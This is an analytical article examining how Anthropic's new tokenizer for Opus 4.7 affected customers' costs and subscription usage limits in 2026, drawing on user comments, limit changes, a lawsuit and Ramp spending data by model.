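The tokenizer can explain only part of the increased usage that customers reported. One subscriber said a routine task that normally used 40 percent of a five-hour limit had used all of it. Producing 1.33 times as many tokens would have raised that 40 percent to about 53 percent. The task also ran on Sonnet, which still had the old tokenizer in April. Other commenters suspected that the new default effort level or very long conversations were the cause.

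Frequent compaction was another complaint. One user's log showed five compactions in 73 minutes, and the user said each could add about four minutes of waiting. Another user liked the more frequent compaction because it kept sessions from getting too long. The new tokenizer may have made compaction more frequent in both cases, because the same conversation now takes more tokens.

### Defenses of the change

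Some commenters thought Anthropic had been open enough. One measured about 30 percent more tokens on code, in line with the announcement, and pointed out that Opus 4.6 was still available. That user cared most about what the new model could do that the old one couldn't.

Others argued that the price of tokens hardly matters compared with the price of labor. One said that $200 a month is an expensive hobby but a negligible business expense, and that a developer's time reviewing and redirecting the model costs far more. Ray's estimate supports this argument, since an 80-turn session cost at most $2.11 more on Opus 4.7. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the new model would cover the difference by saving 76 seconds of their time. The argument is weaker for hobbyists and for agents that run without supervision.

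A related defense was that Opus 4.7 did better work. One commenter would pay 20 percent more for a session that brought a product 20 percent closer to completion, and probably for one that brought it only 10 percent closer. Another asked, about the same price increase, whether most users would notice the improvement, and compared it to replacing an 8K screen with a 16K one.

Users who tested Opus 4.7 reported mixed results. One found the output much better. Another ran their own instruction-following tests, and Opus 4.7 did no better than Opus 4.6 and sometimes worse. A third gave Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same instructions for planning and writing code, and GPT-5.4 still did better. One user found Opus "amazing" one day and barely usable the next.

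The developer Manton Reece expected more developers to move to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because of the 40 percent increase Willison had estimated. He didn't expect them to move quickly, because people are comfortable with their workflows and the models change nearly every month.

These comments are a poor sample of Anthropic's customers. A discussion about higher costs attracts people who have noticed them, and most participants were programmers with at most two days' experience of the model. Readers gave the post 535 points, which measure interest in the subject, not agreement with the complaints. Large companies are nearly absent from such discussions, but Anthropic told investors that it had 6,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year, according to a Financial Times story that Willison (2026) summarized in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools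 thrive*.

### What subscribers get for a flat fee

Pro and Max subscribers have had two usage limits, one for each five-hour session and one for each week. If Anthropic counts usage in tokens, an unchanged limit now allows less text, which affects only subscribers who reach it. For someone who uses the whole allowance of a $100 plan, a tokenizer that produces 1.325 times as many tokens for the same text has the same effect as paying $132.50 for the amount of text the plan used to allow.

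Anthropic doesn't publish how it counts usage. Its help pages say that usage depends on the complexity of the task, the model, the length of the conversation and the features used, as 林 (2026) reports in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*. The tokenizer's effect on a usage limit depends on the counting method. It would not affect a limit on hours or messages, but it would shrink a limit on tokens. It would shrink a limit on the dollar value of tokens at list price by the same proportion, because the list price per token did not change.

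In June, a subscriber named Karl Kahn sued Anthropic over its promise of "5x or 20x more usage" on the Max plans. His *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) does not mention the tokenizer. Anthropic replied that customers should understand the extra usage as applying to each session, and in November a judge let some of the claims proceed, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026).

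Subscribers to other companies' products could also get less use from their allowance. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, counted each request to a more expensive model as several requests. A Hacker News commenter noted that its multiplier for Opus had risen from 3 to 7.5, so the same allowance covered 60 percent fewer Opus requests. The new tokenizer alone would have justified a multiplier of about 4.

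### Higher limits in April, May and September

Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said that Anthropic had raised subscribers' limits because Opus 4.7 uses more thinking tokens. Tunguz quotes him as saying that the increase was "to make up for it" in a discussion of the tokenizer, but the remark doesn't establish that Anthropic also meant to compensate for the new tokenizer.

The size of the April increase in limits is uncertain. One Hacker News commenter who linked to Cherny's post couldn't tell whether it was large enough to offset the new token counts. At a ratio of 1.325, limits would have to rise by 32.5 percent to offset the tokenizer alone. If additional thinking also made a session's text 20 percent longer, limits would have to rise by 59 percent.

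On 13 May, Anthropic temporarily raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50 percent. The increase was due to end on 13 July, but Anthropic extended it to 19 July, then 31 August, then 13 September, according to *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026). On 14 September, Anthropic introduced a permanent increase of 25 percent over the standard limits for Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans.

Suppose that Anthropic counts the limits in tokens and that a subscriber's text makes 1.325 times as many tokens as before. With limits 50 percent higher, the subscriber could process 1.5 ÷ 1.325 = 1.13 times as much text as on Opus 4.6, or about 13 percent more. With limits 25 percent higher, the result is 1.25 ÷ 1.325 = 0.94, or about 6 percent less. The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of text, using Ray's ratios and setting the old weekly amount at 100:

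| Text | Token ratio | Standard limit | From 13 May (+50%) | From 14 September (+25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Japanese | 1.01 | 99 | 149 | 124 |
| Python | 1.29 | 78 | 116 | 97 |
| Mixed Claude Code content | 1.325 | 75 | 113 | 94 |
| Technical documentation | 1.47 | 68 | 102 | 85 |

During the temporary increase, even a subscriber who sent only technical documentation could process slightly more text than before the tokenizer change. The permanent increase fully offsets the change only for text whose token count rose by 25% or less, and the count for most code rose by slightly more.

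The table leaves out the April increase and the additional thinking. If the standard limit already included an April increase of 6 percent or more, subscribers with mixed coding content would be no worse off in September than on Opus 4.6. Longer thinking would have the opposite effect. A higher weekly limit doesn't help someone who runs out during a five-hour session. paddo lists a doubling of hourly limits among Anthropic's other changes in 2026, and that doubling may have helped those users more.

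Many subscribers experienced the September change as a cut because they had become used to the higher limits. The drop from 150 to 125 percent of the standard limit is a 17 percent reduction, regardless of the tokenizer. Anthropic led its 29 August announcement with the 25 percent increase and gave the 17 percent reduction in a second post in the same thread. Some people on Hacker News called this "doublespeak". paddo disagreed that it was a lie, since Anthropic had published both figures and both were true, but thought the company should have led with the reduction.

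paddo argues that the limit is the real price of a subscription, because Anthropic can change it without changing the monthly fee. By one user's estimate, a set of Max accounts costing $800 a month provided tokens worth about $12,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or $15 of tokens for each dollar. A heavy subscriber could therefore lose a quarter of the allowance and still pay far less than a developer who buys by the token.

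None of the announcements that paddo quotes mention the tokenizer, so there is no direct evidence that Anthropic raised the weekly limits to offset it. Anthropic could also have raised them because it had more computing capacity or wanted to keep users from leaving for competitors.

Anthropic changed the plans again on 30 October. The $100 plan became Max, and the $200 plan became Ultra. According to 林, the help pages now give Max five times Pro's weekly usage and Ultra ten times, and verified Ultra accounts no longer have a five-hour limit. Subscribers can use these figures to compare the plans, but not to work out how many tokens or how much text any plan includes.

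### Spending by model in July

The best public evidence of what companies did comes from Ramp, which provides credit cards to businesses. Its AI index uses billing data from 70,000 companies. Willison lists Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models for July 2026:

| Model | Share of spending | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28.0% | New |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | Old |
| Fable 5 | 8.0% | New |
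| Opus 4.6 | 6.9% | Old |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.6% | New |
| Opus 5 | 3.5% | New |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.7% | New |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3% | Old |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | Old |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.7% | Old |

The ten shares add up to 63 percent. The smallest is 0.7 percent, so filling the gap would take more than 50 additional models, and Anthropic doesn't sell that many. The rest may be spending that Ramp couldn't assign to a model, such as subscription fees. Comparisons between the listed models are therefore more reliable than the shares themselves.

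In July, the three Opus models with the new tokenizer together received 33.2 of the 40.8 percentage points of spending that went to Opus, or 81 percent. Opus 4.7 received a quarter as much spending as Opus 4.6, but this is weak evidence that customers rejected the tokenizer, because those who had accepted Opus 4.7 had little reason to stay on it. Opus 4.8 had been available since at least early June, at the same list price and with the same tokenizer.

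This figure somewhat overstates how much of the work moved, because the same text costs more on the newer models. Dividing spending on those models by a token ratio of 1.33 lowers their share to about 77 percent. If the unassigned spending follows a similar pattern, most Opus work at these companies had still moved to the new tokenizer.

More than three months after Opus 4.7 came out, Opus 4.6 still accounted for about 17 percent of the Opus spending. Some customers may have stayed with Opus 4.6 to avoid the newer model's higher token counts. Others may have preferred the old model's behavior or didn't want to retest their software.

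Sonnet customers, unlike Opus customers, had no price increase to avoid. Sonnet 5 cost about 13 percent less than Sonnet 4.6 for the same typical text and was available throughout July, yet customers spent 2.3 times as much on Sonnet 4.6 that month. Customers can evidently be slow to switch even when switching saves money. But Opus customers had had much longer to switch, so delay is a less convincing explanation for those still on Opus 4.6.

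Customers seem to respond to price when the difference is large. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and customers spent less than a third as much on it. Willison thinks its cost made it less popular, though customers may also have spent less on it because Opus was good enough for most tasks. The effect of the new tokenizer was smaller and harder to see on a price list.

Ramp's figures cover a single month and don't record why companies chose a model. They leave out individual subscribers. Because they measure dollars, a few large companies could account for much of a model's share. They also can't show how many customers tried Opus 4.7 in April, disliked the bill and went back.

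The April and May usage data from Jellyfish and OpenRouter covers costs for people who had switched to Opus 4.7, but neither company published the share who stayed on Opus 4.6. Weekly spending by model for the same group of customers, starting before the release, would show how many stayed or returned.

Anthropic's total revenue showed no sign that customers were leaving in large numbers. Willison reports that its annualized revenue, which projects the current pace over a full year, rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. The tokenizer probably contributed little to that increase, since Opus 4.7 had already been on sale for weeks by May. OpenAI's annualized revenue also grew quickly, rising 35 percent between the start of July and late August.

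Growth at both companies neither confirms nor rules out the move to Codex that Reece expected. paddo thinks professionals who run into Claude's limits tend to keep their subscription and rely more on another they already pay for. Those users would still pay Anthropic the full monthly fee while giving more of their work to Codex.
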